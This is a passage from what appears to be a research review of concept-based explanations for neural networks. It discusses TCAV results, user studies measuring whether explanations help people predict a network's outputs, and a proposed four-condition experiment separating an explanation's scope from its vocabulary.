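The results for adding arched eyebrows are consistent, because adding them can raise the score in almost every image without raising it enough to change the label. The results for removing them are harder to reconcile. TCAV implies that removal would almost never raise the score for men, yet removal changed the label to "attractive" for 21.4% of them. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the concept vector also contains correlated concepts, whereas the generated images change only the eyebrows. In a nonlinear network, a small step away from the concept and its complete removal can also have opposite effects.

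The framework can identify what produces an output only if its causal model and generator are accurate. A large language model helped choose the direction of the causal links, and the researchers checked the generated images by eye. They acknowledge that the images with grey hair were poorer in quality, which could have contributed to the change in label. The generator also treats age as either young or old, so it may make a middle-aged person look younger when it should alter only the eyebrows. One could estimate this error by regenerating each image without changing any concept and counting how often the label changes.

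### Predicting the network's output

None of these tests show whether people can use an explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls the evidence from user studies of explanations in general mixed. A common test in these studies is simulatability, which measures how well people predict a model's outputs.

*Best of both worlds* used this test with 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners, who predicted whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Everyone received basic information about the network. One group got no explanation, another got the average importance of six concepts for the class, and a third got these averages plus the ICS values for each image. The table gives each group's average accuracy. The study treated a label as correct if at least 80% of participants chose it, and called an image difficult if no label reached 80%.

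| Images | No explanation (27 people) | Class (28 people) | Class and image (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 19 that the network got right | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 11 that the network got wrong | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 10 difficult ones | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

(The lower three rows imply overall accuracies of about 0.66, 0.65 and 0.78, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain.)

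The class explanation did not help and may have hurt slightly. Adding the explanations of single images helped overall, but the improvement was not significant for images that the network got wrong, where an explanation would be especially useful. Adding them also made participants agree more about what the network would do. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.60, compared with 0.35 without explanations and 0.28 with the class explanation.

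The researchers point out that predicting single images is a local task and that many of the images were edge cases, so the study may have underrated the class explanation. No participants saw only the explanations of single images, so it is unclear whether the class explanation contributed to the third group's success.

Participants may even have been able to answer correctly without understanding any of the concepts, by saying "no" whenever the ICS values were small. These values describe parts of a change in the network's output, so they tend to be close to 0 when the network does not label an image "zebra". For example, all the values were 0 for a cross between a donkey and a zebra, which the network did not label "zebra".

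*CRAFT* used a protocol that makes this less likely. Participants first studied images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for new images. The table gives their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so values above 1 mean the explanations helped.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
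| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts of the class only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with concept maps for single images | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For huskies and wolves, where the task was to discover a bias, average accuracy rose from 62% without explanations to 85% when people saw the concepts of the class, and to 94% when they also saw the maps. The leaves were hard for people without training in botany, and the explanations helped a little. The foxes represented complicated failures of the network, and no explanation helped. People who saw either version of CRAFT were right about half the time, compared with 60% for people without explanations.

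The concepts of a class helped participants in the husky study but not experts in the zebra study, possibly because the tasks differ. Participants in the husky study had to learn a general rule that they did not know. In the zebra study, experts learned that a network associates zebras with stripes, which they would probably have guessed, and then had to judge unusual images.

Achtibat and colleagues asked people on an online platform whether a black border around an image had influenced a network's prediction. They had trained one network that relied on the border and another that did not. They assigned 25 participants to each of five explanation methods. Guessing would be right half the time.

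| Method | Correctly reported an influence | Correctly reported no influence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation with reference images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Two other heatmap methods, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, also did worse than concept relevance propagation. Users of integrated gradients were the least accurate but the most confident, at 77%, compared with 76% for concept relevance propagation. Participants rated concept relevance propagation the least clear. Confidence and perceived clarity are therefore poor substitutes for measuring accuracy. The participants knew which cue to look for, so the study does not show that they would have discovered the border themselves.

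### Recognising the concepts

Other experiments test whether people see what the examples of a concept have in common. For *CRAFT*, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople looked at five image crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class, and tried to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Experts succeeded in 70.2% of cases with ordinary concepts and 74.8% with sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. For laypeople, the increase from 61.1% to 67.0% was only just statistically significant.

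The same people also saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two it fitted better. Both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This is weak evidence for the method, because the images in a narrower set are normally more alike.

In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants did a matching task like the one in the HU-MCD study and also described the concepts in one or two words. The researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same concept were. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged each concept from the ten images that activated it most strongly, with or without a map of the relevant pixels. These tests can show that people find a concept coherent, but not that the network uses it.

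### Separating scope from vocabulary

A heatmap for one image differs from the concepts of a class in both scope (one input versus a group) and vocabulary (features such as pixels versus concepts). If people do better with the concepts, either difference could be responsible. The same problem arises with concept relevance propagation, which adds both concepts and reference images from other inputs.

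The zebra study and the two versions of CRAFT keep the vocabulary fixed, but they only compare a class explanation with the same explanation plus local ones. In *GnnXemplar* (2025), people compared a picture and a text that explained a class in the same graph network, so both explanations had the same scope. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a text classifier's outputs for beer reviews with 98.3% accuracy using the paper's method and 83.3% using another concept-based method. That comparison varies how the researchers found the concepts.

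*ConSim* (2025) replaces the human participants with large language models, which makes it easier to compare many concept-based methods. It reports that these models rank the methods consistently. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can make predictions without using the explanations, so a correct prediction does not prove that an explanation was useful.

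None of these studies separates the effect of scope from the effect of using concepts. An experiment could do so with four groups of participants, each of which sees a different combination. The accuracies here are invented:

| | One input | Group of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 60% | 62% |
| Concepts | 70% | 80% |

The usual comparison, between features for one input and concepts for a group, gives a difference of 20 points. Switching to concepts adds $(10 + 18)/2 = 14$ points on average, and switching to a group adds $(2 + 10)/2 = 6$. In this example, most of the benefit comes from the concepts, and switching to a group helps much more when the explanation uses concepts.

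The network, the test images and the time for studying the explanations should be the same in all four conditions, and a fifth group should receive no explanation. Participants should predict the network's output for new images without seeing the explanations for those images, because the scores could reveal the answers. They should also do a task about groups of images, such as identifying the kind of image on which the network makes the most mistakes. Without this task, the experiment could favour local explanations, as the zebra study may have done.

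Group explanations in terms of features are hard to produce for ordinary photographs, because the same pixel shows different things in different images. This problem does not arise with tabular data, or with images in which each part is always in the same position, such as aligned brain scans.

In the zebra study, participants' accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.08 within each group. With the same variation, a study with about 20 people per condition would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 5 percentage points. It would need about 80 people per condition to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the effect of scope between features and concepts.
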